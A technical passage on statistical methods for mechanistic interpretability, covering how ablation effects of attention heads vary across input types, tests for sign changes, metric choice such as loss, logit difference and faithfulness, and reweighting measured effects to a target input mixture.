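The first part is the variance between types and the second is the variance within them. If half of the passages are repeated text, the variance for head A is 0.90 between types and 1.25 within them, so the types account for 42% of the total. For head C the variances are 0.16 and 1.22, so the types account for only 12%, even though the head's effect changes sign. The types can therefore matter even when their share is small, but a small share means that the type effect is a poor prediction for any single passage and that a better division of the inputs may exist. The shares also depend on the mixture, as Lewontin's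 argument implies. With 5% repeated text, they fall to 33% for head A and 3% for head C.

The estimated effects for different types vary more than the true effects because each estimate contains sampling error. Suppose a head has the same average effect on each of ten types, the standard deviation within each type is 1.0, and the researcher tests 50 inputs per type. The highest and lowest estimates will differ by about 0.44 on average, which is more than head B's effect on prose. Boos and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the estimates, which in this example leaves a variance of zero on average.

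### Effects that differ in size and effects that differ in sign

Statisticians call an interaction quantitative if the effects differ only in size, and qualitative if some effects are positive and others negative. Head A's interaction is quantitative and head C's is qualitative, so only head C's average effect can change sign with the mixture of input types.

The test of equal type effects can't tell the two apart. The most widely used test for a change of sign is the one that Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published in 1985. Its null hypothesis is that no two types have effects with opposite signs. The researcher divides each estimate by its standard error, squares the result, and adds up the squares for the positive and the negative estimates separately. The test statistic Q is the smaller of the two sums, so it is large only if there is strong evidence for effects in both directions.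 The formula for the p-value in SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, the manual for a statistics program, is

p = Σ_{h=1}^{G−1} P(χ²_h > Q) × Binomial(h; G − 1, ½),

where χ²_h is a chi-squared variable with h degrees of freedom and the last term is the probability of h heads in G − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

For head A, both estimates are positive, so Q is zero and there is no evidence of a change of sign. For head C, the squares are 12.5 for repeated text and 2.0 for prose, so Q = 2.0. With two types, the p-value is half the chi-squared tail probability, or 0.079. The 100 passages provide strong evidence that head C's two effects differ, but they don't establish that the effects have opposite signs, because the effect on prose might be zero or slightly negative.

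With two types, Miller, Molinari and Stoye (2024), in *Testing Sign Congruence Between Two Parameters*, recommend concluding at the 5% level that the effects have opposite signs if the estimates do and each is more than 1.64 standard errors from zero. This threshold is strict enough for two estimates because both have to pass it. A false alarm is most likely when one true effect is zero and the other is so large that its sign is beyond doubt. In that case, only the estimate of the zero effect can cause a false alarm, and only if its sign is opposite to that of the large effect. If both true effects are zero, the rule gives a false alarm 0.5% of the time.

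That caution makes the Gail–Simon test weak when effects are small. Gail and Simon's own data came from a trial that compared two treatments in four groups of patients. The differences in the share of patients free of disease after three years were +16.3, −11.4, −4.7 and −15.1 percentage points. The test of equal effects gives a p-value of about 0.01 on these figures, but the Gail–Simon test gives 0.0877. *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) reports that a newer test, by Zhao and colleagues, gives 0.0403 on the same data. The Gail–Simon p-value also depends on the metric, and falls to about 0.03 when effects are measured as relative hazards instead of percentage points.

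Boos and colleagues calculated how often the Gail–Simon test would miss a real change of sign. In their example, a trial with ten centres has just enough patients for an 80% chance of detecting the average effect. If the treatment does as much harm in two centres as it does good on average, the test has at most a 35% chance of detecting the change of sign. In one of their simulations with five groups, the test of equal effects detected a difference in 77% of runs, while the Gail–Simon test detected the change of sign in 4%. They warn that researchers who see a significant interaction and then a non-significant Gail–Simon test may wrongly dismiss the interaction as unimportant.

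A researcher studying a language model can usually solve this problem by running more text. An 80% chance of detecting head C's change of sign requires about 155 passages of each type. The effect is weaker on prose, and the weaker effect determines this number, so adding prose passages helps much more than adding passages of repeated text.

### Types that are too coarse

A test can find differences only between the types it compares. Head C's opposite effects on repeated and other text cancel when a quarter of the passages are repeated text. If a researcher divides the inputs into news and code, and each contains that share of repeated text, the head's average effect is zero in both. The test then correctly finds no interaction with domain, but it misses the difference between repeated and other text.

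This would be barely visible in the spread of the effects, because the standard deviation within each domain would be 1.11, compared with 1.0 for prose alone. Clustering is more likely to help if many heads respond to repetition, because their effects would rise and fall together across passages.

Dividing the inputs into more types reduces the risk of cancellation but leaves fewer inputs in each type. Four languages, five domains and three levels of difficulty make 60 types, so a dataset of 3,000 inputs has an average of 50 per type. That may be too few to detect a change of sign, as the example of head C shows.

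### Too many tests

If a researcher tests all 144 heads of GPT-2 small for an interaction with one label at the 5% level, about seven will look significant by chance even if no head has an interaction. The Bonferroni correction is a simple remedy that divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 144 tests the threshold becomes 0.00035, and head C passes narrowly with its p-value of 0.0003. If the researcher tries 20 labels on every head, the 2,880 tests lower the threshold to 0.000017. Head A would still pass easily, but head C would not. With 155 passages of each type, head C would be expected to pass this lower threshold too.

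The correction for multiple comparisons has to count every label the researcher tried, including unreported ones that showed no difference. A researcher can also search freely in one half of the data and then test only the few most promising interactions in the other half. This keeps the number of final tests small and gives unbiased estimates of effects that looked large in the first half partly by luck.

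### Clusters tested on the inputs that formed them

Grouping inputs by their measured effects creates a difference between the groups even when no types exist. Suppose an attention head's effects on 100 inputs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.0, and nothing about the inputs predicts which effects are large. If the inputs are split into those with the 50 largest effects and those with the 50 smallest, the two means will differ by about 1.6, or 13 standard errors. A standard significance test would be misleading here because it assumes the groups were fixed before anyone looked at the effects.

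Testing on new inputs avoids this artificial difference between clusters only if the researcher can assign the inputs to clusters without using their measured effects. If the researcher puts each new input in the cluster with the most similar effects, the same problem returns. The researcher needs a rule based on the text, such as which name comes first, and can then sort new prompts by that rule and ablate the head on them.

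Franco and colleagues used the same prompts to form their prompt families and to compare them. Their result is less circular than the example above, because they fixed the name orders and wordings before clustering, and the families corresponded to those labels. But the sharp contrast between the representative circuits would be more convincing if it also appeared in new prompts.

### Sampling noise that looks like an interaction

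Researchers often compare whole circuits, rather than single effects, across datasets, and a circuit has no simple standard error. If the circuits found on an English dataset and a French one share half their connections, the difference may be due to language, or it may be no larger than the difference between two samples in the same language.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much circuits change when only the data change. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one trained further to follow instructions, on the two-name task, subject–verb agreement, and completing a span of years with a later year. They scored every connection with a fast approximation of the effect of replacing its value with the value from an altered prompt, then built a circuit from the connections with high average scores.

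The data varied in three ways. Bootstrap resampling drew 100 datasets from the original one with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. The meta-dataset condition used new datasets generated from the same broader distribution of prompts, and the third condition used paraphrased prompts. The two measures were the Jaccard overlap between the connections of each pair of circuits, and the circuit error, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

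The subject–verb prompts were too simple to paraphrase, so the published average for paraphrasing leaves out that task. The averages in the last two columns below include only the five model–task combinations that all three conditions share.

| Change to the data | Circuit error | Jaccard overlap | Error, shared tasks | Overlap, shared tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.440 | 0.561 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
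| New meta-dataset | 0.300 | 0.790 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.150 | 0.799 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

On the shared tasks, paraphrasing no longer has a much lower error than new datasets, but bootstrap resampling looks even less stable than before.

Méloux and colleagues attribute the instability to how widely a connection's effect varies from prompt to prompt. When they computed the effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation was often about half the mean. With the fast approximation, it was often larger than the mean. The average score therefore depends on which prompts are in the sample, and a small change in score can add or remove a connection at the selection step. Many of the circuits are also tiny, so a few differences greatly reduce their overlap. If two circuits have seven connections each and differ in two of them, their overlap is only 0.56. The only perfect overlap under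 resampling, for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, came from circuits with a single connection.

This explains why resampling changes the circuits, but not why it changes them more than new datasets do. New datasets of the same size also contain the sampling noise that the bootstrap is designed to imitate, so the conditions probably differed in some other way, such as the number or kind of prompts. On the two-name task, the circuit error for the base Llama model was 0.66 under resampling and 0.15 with new datasets, a large gap for two samples of similar prompts. The results are therefore good evidence that resampling alone can change a circuit a great deal, but weak evidence that circuits are robust to rewording.

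The circuit that the method finds depends on its settings as well as the data. On the task with years, two configurations found circuits in the instruction-trained Llama model with an overlap of 0.086, although their errors were similar, at 0.20 and 0.19. Circuits with similar function can therefore differ in structure, so a comparison between input types has to use the same settings for both.

Méloux and colleagues suggest, as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable, an average overlap above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only one of their eight combinations of model and task met this threshold, and its circuits each had a single connection.

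For a comparison between types, the more useful baseline is the overlap between circuits found on random splits of the prompts. The researcher can pool the English and French prompts, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, find a circuit for each group and record the overlap. Repeating this many times shows how much two circuits tend to differ when language plays no part. If the overlap between the English and French circuits is smaller than the overlap in 95% of the random pairs, the difference is unlikely to be sampling noise.

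## How the choice of metric creates or hides differences between input types

The tests for an interaction compared effects measured as differences in loss. Under a different metric, the same ablation can have unequal effects on two input types even if it changed their loss equally, or the reverse.

### Interactions depend on the scale

Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, illustrate the problem with data on drugs for high blood pressure. Without treatment, 15 in 1,000 patients in a lower-risk group had a stroke within five years, compared with 200 in 1,000 in a higher-risk group. Treatment multiplied the risk by 0.6 in both groups, so the risk ratio is the same for both. But the risk difference is much larger in the higher-risk group, where treatment prevented 80 strokes per 1,000 patients, compared with 6 per 1,000 in the lower-risk group.

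A treatment's effect can be the same in two groups when measured as a ratio but not when measured as a difference, and both descriptions are correct. If a treatment multiplies the risk by r in groups with baseline risks b₁ and b₂, it changes the risk by (r − 1)b₁ in the first and (r − 1)b₂ in the second. These changes are equal only if the baselines are equal or the treatment does nothing. So if the baselines differ and the treatment has an effect, that effect must differ between the groups on at least one of the two scales.

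Language models predict some kinds of text much better than others, so their baselines differ widely between input types. In the invented example below, ablating a component raises the mean loss by 0.2 on both code and prose. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean loss, and the typical probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the correct tokens. The accuracies can't be calculated from the losses, because accuracy depends only on whether the correct token is the most probable one.

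| Metric | Code, intact → ablated | Prose, intact → ablated | Effect on code | Effect on prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 1.0 → 1.2 | 3.0 → 3.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Perplexity, as a ratio | 2.72 → 3.32 | 20.1 → 24.5 | × 1.22 | × 1.22 |
| Perplexity, as a difference | 2.72 → 3.32 | 20.1 → 24.5 | +0.60 | +4.45 |
| Typical probability | 0.368 → 0.301 | 0.050 → 0.041 | −0.067 | −0.009 |
| Accuracy | 70% → 69% | 30% → 26% | −1 point | −4 points |

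The component appears about seven times as important for prose if the researcher subtracts perplexities, and about seven times as important for code if the researcher subtracts typical probabilities. It appears equally important for both if the researcher subtracts losses.

A change of sign is harder to create or remove by changing the metric. Perplexity always rises with mean loss, so if ablating a component raises the mean loss on one input type and lowers it on another, it does the same to perplexity. This may not hold if the new metric transforms the loss on each input before averaging. Suppose that ablation changes the probability of the correct token from 0.9 to 0.5 on one input and from 0.01 to 0.1 on another. The mean probability falls from 0.455 to 0.30, which makes the component look useful, but the mean loss also falls, from 2.36 to 1.50, which makes it look harmful.

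### How effects on each type combine

Colnet and colleagues call a measure collapsible if its value for a population is always a weighted average of its values for the subgroups, with positive weights that sum to one. The weights may depend on the outcomes without treatment but not on the outcomes with treatment. A measure is directly collapsible if the weights are the subgroups' shares of the population.

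Let a_g be the mean outcome of the intact network on inputs of type g, and b_g the mean outcome after ablation. The difference b_g − a_g is directly collapsible, so the aggregate influence I(p) is the average of the type effects, weighted by each type's share of the inputs.

For a ratio, each b_g has to be rewritten as a_g × (b_g / a_g), which brings the baseline into the weights:

(Σ_g p_g b_g) / (Σ_g p_g a_g) = Σ_g w_g (b_g / a_g), where w_g = p_g a_g / Σ_h p_h a_h.

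In *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework*, Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2017) interpret the weight w_g for a risk ratio as the subgroup's share of the people who would have the outcome without treatment. For a ratio of accuracies, w_g is the input type's share of the questions that the intact model answers correctly.

In the invented example, the accuracy ratios are 0.986 for code and 0.867 for prose. If half of the tokens are code, overall accuracy falls from 50% to 47.5%, a ratio of 0.95. A plain average of the two ratios gives 0.926, which is too low because code originally supplies 70% of the correct predictions. Weighting the ratios by 0.7 and 0.3 gives 0.95.

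The weights can be very uneven. About 53% of the stroke patients were in the higher-risk group, but that group would have had 94% of the strokes without treatment, so it gets 94% of the weight in the overall risk ratio. Colnet and colleagues give 53% as the share in the lower-risk group, but only assigning it to the higher-risk group reproduces their overall risk difference of −0.045.

No such weights exist for the odds ratio, where the odds are the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of its absence. In an example from Huitfeldt and colleagues, a drug raises the risk of an outcome from 0.5 to 0.75 in men and from 0.25 to 0.5 in women, so the odds ratio is 3 in both groups. In a population that is 25% men, the overall risk rises from 0.3125 to 0.5625, which gives an odds ratio of 2.83, whereas any weighted average of the two groups' odds ratios would be 3. The gap is much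 larger in an example from Colnet and colleagues, whose counts give an odds ratio of about 6 in each sex but 3.9 overall. Neither example involves confounding. The gap arises because the odds are a curved function of the probability, so averaging the probabilities and then converting to odds gives a different result from converting first and then averaging.

### What this means for interpretability metrics

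A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. The logit difference is the correct answer's logit minus a wrong answer's, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Ablating a component therefore changes this difference by the logarithm of an odds ratio, which might seem to rule out reweighting.

A patient either has a stroke or does not, so medical researchers can calculate odds only for groups, and the odds ratio for a whole group may not be an average of the ratios for its subgroups. A network assigns probabilities on every input, so an interpretability researcher can calculate the change in the logit difference on each prompt and then average the changes. This mean is directly collapsible, meaning that it equals the average of the means for each input type, weighted by each type's share of the prompts. The same is true of the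 mean change in loss or in probability. The problem with odds arises for networks only if the researcher averages the probabilities or accuracies first and then compares the odds.

Perplexity ratios for different input types should be averaged as logarithms, because the overall ratio is the exponential of the average change in loss. This makes the overall ratio the geometric mean of the ratios for each type, weighted by each type's share of the tokens. Head A raises the loss by 2.0 on repeated text and 0.1 on prose, so its perplexity ratios are 7.39 and 1.11. On an even mixture the overall ratio is 2.86, while the ordinary average of the two ratios is 4.25.

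The increase in perplexity on a mixture of input types may not be a weighted average of the increases on each type. Suppose that ablation raises perplexity from 2 to 4 on code and from 50 to 52 on prose, an increase of 2 on each. On an even mixture, perplexity rises from √(2 × 50) = 10 to √(4 × 52) = 14.4. This increase of 4.4 is more than twice the increase on either type.

### Ratios of averages and averages of ratios

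Faithfulness is usually the strength of a behaviour after a researcher ablates everything outside the circuit, divided by its strength in the full model. The strength could be, for example, the logit difference between two names. With several prompts, the researcher can average the numerators and denominators before dividing, or divide on each prompt and average the ratios.

Suppose a full model has a logit difference of 4.0 on nine prompts and 0.02 on a tenth. The circuit has 3.6 on the nine and 0.42 on the tenth, so it is off by 0.4 on every prompt. The ratio of averages is 3.282 / 3.602, or 91%. The faithfulness on individual prompts is 90% for each of the nine and 2,100% for the tenth, and these ratios average 291%.

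Miller and colleagues found a difference of this kind in the published circuit for the two-name task in GPT-2 small. Averaging the percentages for individual prompts gave substantially higher scores than the original researchers' method of dividing the averages. A few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and recommended reporting the worst case as well as the average.

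The average of ratios is a mean of single-prompt scores, so it is easy to reweight, but a few prompts with tiny denominators can determine its value. The ratio of averages is more stable, and it is collapsible with weights proportional to p_g times the full model's average behaviour on type g. These weights are all positive only if the model favours the correct answer on average in every type. They also give little influence to types where the behaviour is weak, even common ones.

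Averaging first doesn't help with a score for a single type if the behaviour is weak throughout it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* provides an example.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimates how far apart two faithfulness scores for the same circuit can be because of resampling alone, with 200 test prompts per task variant. The median gap was 5.6 percentage points. For one variant, a puzzle about coloured boxes, the gap was about 122 points because the model scored almost the same with an empty circuit as with all its components, which left the denominator of the faithfulness score close to zero.

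### Extreme scores on single prompts

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that a circuit's very poor score on one prompt usually results from how the score is defined, rather than from the circuit lacking something the model needs for that prompt. They measure unfaithfulness, the distance between faithfulness and its ideal value of 1.

One possible cause was that researchers choose a circuit's connections by their average scores over many prompts, so the circuit may suit some prompts better than others. Wu and colleagues removed this cause by finding a separate circuit for each prompt. On one subject–verb agreement template in GPT-2 small, most prompts then had low unfaithfulness, but one still reached about 20. On that prompt, a circuit with 31 connections had an unfaithfulness of 0.27, while some larger circuits reached about 80. A small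 circuit can match the model's output on a single prompt by coincidence, and adding connections can destroy the match even if they make the circuit more like the model overall.

They then compared the scores with the size of the denominator. Unfaithfulness tended to be higher on prompts where the full model's behaviour was weak, but the absolute gap between circuit and model, before the division, tended to be smaller. One would expect this if small denominators produce the extreme scores.

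Division is only part of the explanation, because a circuit of fixed size also captures a smaller fraction of a weak behaviour. Wu and colleagues found that when the behaviour is stronger, the most important connections contribute much more, while the many minor ones change little. They call this selective contribution scaling. The minor connections outside the circuit therefore make up a larger part of the total when the behaviour is weak.

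The evidence consists of rank correlations, so it can't show that every extreme score is harmless. The subject–verb example also uses differences in probability, which can be small just because the model assigns little probability to any verb. But the same general pattern appeared in a second model, Pythia-160M, and on the two-name task, where Wu and colleagues used logit differences. Some correlations were not significant, particularly on templates where nearly all prompts had low unfaithfulness.

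Wu and colleagues prefer the ratio of averages because large relative errors on prompts with weak behaviour have little effect on it. However, errors in opposite directions can cancel, which was part of Miller and colleagues' concern. One way to prevent this is to average the absolute gaps before dividing by the average behaviour. In the example with ten prompts, this gives an error of 0.4 / 3.602, or 11%, compared with 9% when the gaps can cancel.

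### Floors and ceilings

A metric with a lower limit can make a component look unimportant on inputs where the model already fails. In the table, a hypothetical component adds 1 to the logit difference on every question. Each question has two possible answers, and all questions in the same table row have the same logit difference.

| Questions | Logit difference | Probability of correct answer | Increase in loss | Accuracy |
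|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 → 4 | 0.993 → 0.982 | 0.01 | 100% → 100% |
| Close | 0.5 → −0.5 | 0.622 → 0.378 | 0.50 | 100% → 0% |
| Failed | −4 → −5 | 0.018 → 0.007 | 0.99 | 0% → 0% |

The component seems to matter only for close questions when we measure its effect on probability or accuracy. Its effect on loss is largest for questions that the model fails and very small for easy ones, where the model is confident and its loss is near zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

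*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) reports such a floor in GPT-2 small. Zhang and Nanda ran the model on two-name sentences with one name changed, restored one head's output from the original sentence, and measured the effect on the original answer. One head was known to work against that answer, so restoring it should have lowered the answer's probability. But the average probability was already only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. Restoring this head lowered it by 0.022, less than the detection threshold of 0.027, so they missed the head with probability but detected it with logit difference. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability fell to 0.0005, and they missed both known negative heads with probability but detected them with logit difference.

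The same problem can affect a comparison between languages. If a model answers four-option questions at the chance level of 25% in Swahili and at 80% in English, ablating a head may lower accuracy only in English. The head may still process Swahili, but the result does show that Swahili users would lose few correct answers if the head were removed, which may be all an engineer wants to know.

A ratio sometimes removes the floor effect. Colnet and colleagues illustrate this with Russian roulette, which kills one in six of the people who would otherwise survive. In a population where nearly everyone is about to die of something else, the risk difference is close to zero, but the ratio of survival rates is still 5/6. Similarly, if ablation makes one in six of a model's correct answers wrong, accuracy falls by 15 points from a baseline of 90% but only 1.7 points from a baseline of 10%. The ratio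 of accuracies is 5/6 in both cases, though it is harder to estimate when the model is rarely right.

### Choosing a metric for later reweighting

The metric determines how other researchers can use the published effects. The table applies when the effect on each input type is available.

| Metric | Weights that give the overall effect | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean change in loss | Shares | No floor on inputs the model fails | Small on inputs the model predicts confidently |
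| Mean change in logit difference | Shares | No floor or ceiling | Depends on the wrong answer chosen for comparison |
| Mean change in probability | Shares | No single prompt can dominate | Floor and ceiling |
| Change in accuracy | Shares | Counts the answers lost | Misses changes that don't alter the top answer |
| Ratio of accuracies | Shares × intact accuracy | Constant if ablation breaks a fixed fraction of correct answers | Noisy where the model is rarely right |
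| Perplexity ratio | Shares, after taking logarithms | Equivalent to the change in loss | Ordinary averaging gives the wrong result |
| Faithfulness, as a ratio of averages | Shares × full model's behaviour | Stable on prompts with weak behaviour | Gives little weight to types with weak behaviour |
| Odds ratio of accuracies | None | Treats right and wrong answers symmetrically | Effects on the types are not enough to recover it |

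Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating several metrics and trust logit difference most when the metrics disagree. Logit difference is close to how a transformer works, since each component adds a vector to a running total from which the model computes the logits. It also ignores components that raise both answers' logits equally. But it can mislead on inputs the model gets wrong, because any damage that makes the model less certain may bring the two logits closer together, which looks like an improvement. Checking the probability of each answer separately can reveal this.

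*Beyond Patching* (2026) argues for probability difference, the probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. It always lies between −1 and 1, which makes it easier to compare across prompts that differ in how much probability the model gives to the two answers together. It also suits tasks with many correct answers, such as any year after a given one, because their probabilities can be added. However, the limits at −1 and 1 also create the floor and ceiling, so the metric is a poor choice for comparing input types on which the model's success differs greatly.

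Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the ablated model's whole output distribution is from the intact model's. It is never negative, whereas changes in logit difference can have either sign, as *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) points out. Head C's opposite effects therefore couldn't cancel in an average divergence, but the average wouldn't show where the head helps and where it harms. The divergence can also become infinite when rounding turns a small probability into zero, as Wu and colleagues found in Pythia-160M. A single such prompt makes the average for its input type infinite.

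If researchers publish the intact and ablated averages for each input type, readers can calculate whichever measure they want. Huitfeldt and colleagues point out that reweighting the two averages separately works for any measure calculated from them, including the odds ratio. In the invented example, if the target is 10% code, ablation lowers overall accuracy from 34% to 30.3%, which is a difference of −3.7 points, a ratio of 0.89 and an odds ratio of 0.84. Reweighting the averages requires both of them to be the same within each type in the target as in the source. Reweighting a difference requires only the difference to be the same, so it may need fewer variables to define the types.

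## Reweighting measured effects to a target mixture

Standardization recomputes the average effect for the target mixture by weighting the effect on each input type by that type's share of the target. It assumes that the effect on each type is the same in the target as in the source, and that the ablation uses the same replacement value for both.

### Standardization step by step

Suppose a researcher measures head A on equal numbers of repeated and prose passages and wants to know its average effect on a pretraining corpus with 5% repeated text. The passages are longer than in the earlier example, so the effects vary less between passages.

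1. Measure the type effects. With 500 passages of each type, the mean effects are 2.0 on repeated text and 0.1 on prose, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.3.
2. Obtain the target shares q_g. Here they are 0.05 and 0.95.
3. Take the weighted sum, Σ_g q_g d_g = 0.05 × 2.0 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.195.
4. Attach a standard error, √(Σ_g q_g² σ_g² / n_g), where σ_g is the standard deviation within type g and n_g is the number of passages. For head A it is √(0.05² × 1.0² / 500 + 0.95² × 0.3² / 500) = 0.013.

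The 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.22. The unweighted average over the 1,000 passages is 1.05, more than five times too high for this corpus. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from prose. The effect on repeated text is less precisely measured, but repeated text makes up so little of the corpus that it contributes only 3% of the variance.

In the second step, the researcher only has to classify a sample of target inputs, without any ablation. But if the sample is small, the shares are uncertain too. In *Reweighting the RCT for generalization*, a paper on applying clinical trial results to other populations, Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2022) show that estimating the shares from m target inputs adds roughly Var[d_g] / m to the variance, where Var[d_g] is the variance of the type effects across target inputs. For head A this is 0.17 / m. If the 5% figure comes from 1,000 classified passages,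 the standard error rises from 0.013 to 0.018, and more ablation cannot bring it below 0.013. With 10,000 classified passages, the standard error is 0.014.

### Weighting single inputs

Another way to get the same result is to weight each input x by w(x) = q(x) / p(x), its probability in the target divided by its probability in the source, and take the weighted average of the effects d(x). With two types, each repeated passage gets the weight 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 and each prose passage gets 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9.

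If the source passages were drawn at random, calculating p from the passages actually drawn is better than using the known source shares. Suppose a source with equal shares yields 520 repeated passages and 480 prose passages. If head B's effect is exactly 0.5 on every repeated passage and 0.4 on every prose passage, weights based on the known shares give an average of 0.391, while weights based on the actual counts give the correct 0.405. Colnet and colleagues prove that, in large samples, using the actual counts never gives a higher variance than using the known shares, and that it is the same as standardization.

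Unequal weights usually waste data. The effective sample size estimates how many inputs drawn directly from the target would give an equally precise average. The usual formula is

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²,

where the sums run over all measured inputs. Moving 1,000 inputs from a 50/50 mixture to 5/95 gives 1,000² / (500 × 0.1² + 500 × 1.9²), or about 552. The opposite move is much more expensive. If only 50 of 1,000 passages are repeated text and the target is an even mixture, those 50 have to supply half of the average, and the effective sample size is 190.

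These figures depend only on the weights, which makes them easy to calculate but sometimes badly wrong. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) point out in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that the same weighted sample can estimate the average of one quantity well and another very badly. The formula's result also never exceeds the actual number of inputs, although inputs from a well-chosen source can be more informative than the same number from the target. Survey statisticians use an equivalent formula, Kish's design effect, which assumes that the weights are uncorrelated with the outcome (*balance*, 2023).

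Head A violates that assumption, because the passages with low weights have the large effects. A random sample of 1,000 passages from the target gives a standard error of 0.0175, partly because the number of repeated passages varies from sample to sample. The reweighted balanced sample gives 0.0129, and a random target sample would need about 1,830 passages to match it. The figure of 552 is right for a head with the same mean effect and the same spread on both types. That figure is useful as a warning about extreme weights, but the standard error from step 4 is the number to report for a particular head.

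When weights differ from input to input, a few very large ones can dominate the average. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found this when they estimated a model's benchmark score from a small labelled subset. Weighting each question by the inverse of its chance of selection did no better than uniform sampling on any of their four benchmarks. They got better results by dividing the questions into five groups and weighting each group by its size.

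### Dividing a measuring budget among types

For a single target, the variance is lowest when the number of inputs of each type is proportional to q_g σ_g, the type's share times its standard deviation. This is Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman described in 1934. If each input of type g takes c_g units of compute to run, the number should be proportional to q_g σ_g / √c_g, so a type that takes four times as much compute per input gets half as many inputs as it otherwise would.

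The table compares four ways to divide 1,000 passages for head A.

| Allocation | Repeated text | Prose | Standard error, target with 5% repeated text | Standard error, target with 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 500 | 500 | 0.013 | 0.023 |
| Proportional to the 5% target | 50 | 950 | 0.012 | 0.071 |
| Neyman for the 5% target | 149 | 851 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| Neyman for the 50% target | 769 | 231 | 0.019 | 0.021 |

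Tuning the allocation to the 5% target gains little on that target and loses a lot on the other. An ablation study also usually measures many heads on the same passages, and the best allocation differs between heads because their standard deviations differ. An equal allocation is a sensible default when there are several heads or targets.

Neyman allocation also requires standard deviations that aren't known in advance. If they are estimated from a small pilot, a type whose pilot effects happen to look similar will then get too few inputs. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) starts from a rule that assigns each new input to the type with the largest value of q_g² σ_g² / (n_g(n_g + 1)), which is the reduction in variance that the input would bring. This rule is optimal at every budget when the standard deviations are known. When they aren't, *TS-Neyman* draws a plausible value for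 each type at random from the range that the data so far allow, so types with few inputs can still be chosen.

On a dataset of online comments, their method had a mean squared error 7% to 14% lower than equal allocation. Two simpler methods that treated the pilot estimates as exact could do more than ten times worse when the pilot was small. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) also reports cases where Neyman allocation with estimated standard deviations did worse than simple random sampling. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), which studies how to allocate human ratings, found that the gain depended on the data and on the model used as a judge. On one preference dataset, the error fell by 3% with one judge and 7% with another.

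So the possible gain is modest and the possible loss is large. Liu and colleagues limit the risk by adding 0.75 to each estimated standard deviation. Since their estimates can't exceed 0.5, no group gets more than 1.67 times as many labels per question as another, apart from rounding. For ablation, a pilot of about 50 inputs per type and a similar limit would be a cautious compromise.

### Types missing from the source

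Standardization requires every type in the target to have been measured in the source, a condition called overlap. Suppose 20% of the target is code, which the researcher never tested, and head A averages 0.195 on the other 80%. The average over the whole target is then 0.156 + 0.2 × d, where d is the unknown effect on code.

Software may return a number anyway. If it skips the missing type, the result is 0.156, which assumes that the head has no effect on code. If it rescales the remaining weights to sum to one, the result is 0.195, which assumes that the effect on code equals the average over everything else. The data support neither assumption. In their paper on effect measures, Colnet and colleagues suggest restricting the target to the part that the source covers, which here would limit the claim to text other than code. By the same formula, head A's average would be negative only if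 ablating the head lowered the loss on code by more than 0.78.

An input type can also be missing from the sample by chance. If it makes up 1% of the source, a random sample of 100 inputs has a 37% chance of containing none of it, and a sample of 500 has a 0.7% chance. Clinical researchers often have to accept such gaps, but someone studying a network can usually collect inputs of the missing type, such as code, and run the ablation on them.

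### When to measure on the target instead

A researcher who has access to the target's inputs and cares only about that target should usually measure the effect directly on those inputs. Direct measurement also captures differences that the available labels miss. Sorting the target sample into types afterwards can still improve precision. For head A, it lowers the standard error from 0.0175 to 0.0116 if the target shares are known.

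Reweighting is more useful when the target's inputs are private. It requires only the share of traffic that falls into each type, which a company could publish without releasing any user's messages. It also saves work when there are several targets, because the same type effects apply to all of them. When traffic drifts, the average can be updated without rerunning the model. For example, if repeated text rises from 5% to 8% of requests, head A's average rises from 0.195 to 0.252. New ablations are necessary when a new type appears or when the inputs within a type change.

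Even a small sample from the target is a useful check on the reweighted figure. With 200 target passages, the standard error for head A is 0.039, so the comparison would probably reveal an error much larger than 0.08.

### Which variables need weighting

Colnet and colleagues show that the number of variables needed for weighting depends on the effect measure. This matters because weighting by every variable that differs between inputs would produce too many input types. Let b(x) be the intact network's loss on input x, and d(x) the change in loss when the component is ablated. Subtracting the intact loss from the ablated loss, b(x) + d(x), leaves only d(x). The difference therefore needs weighting only by variables that modify the effect and are distributed differently in the source and target. Other measures still depend on b(x), so they generally need weighting by every variable that predicts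 the loss and is distributed differently in the two.

In one of their simulations, six variables predict the outcome. Variables 1, 2 and 5 also modify the effect, and variables 1 to 4 have different distributions in the two populations. Weighting by variables 1 and 2 was enough to recover the effect in the target population when it was measured as a difference. Recovering it with the other measures required weighting by variables 1 to 4.

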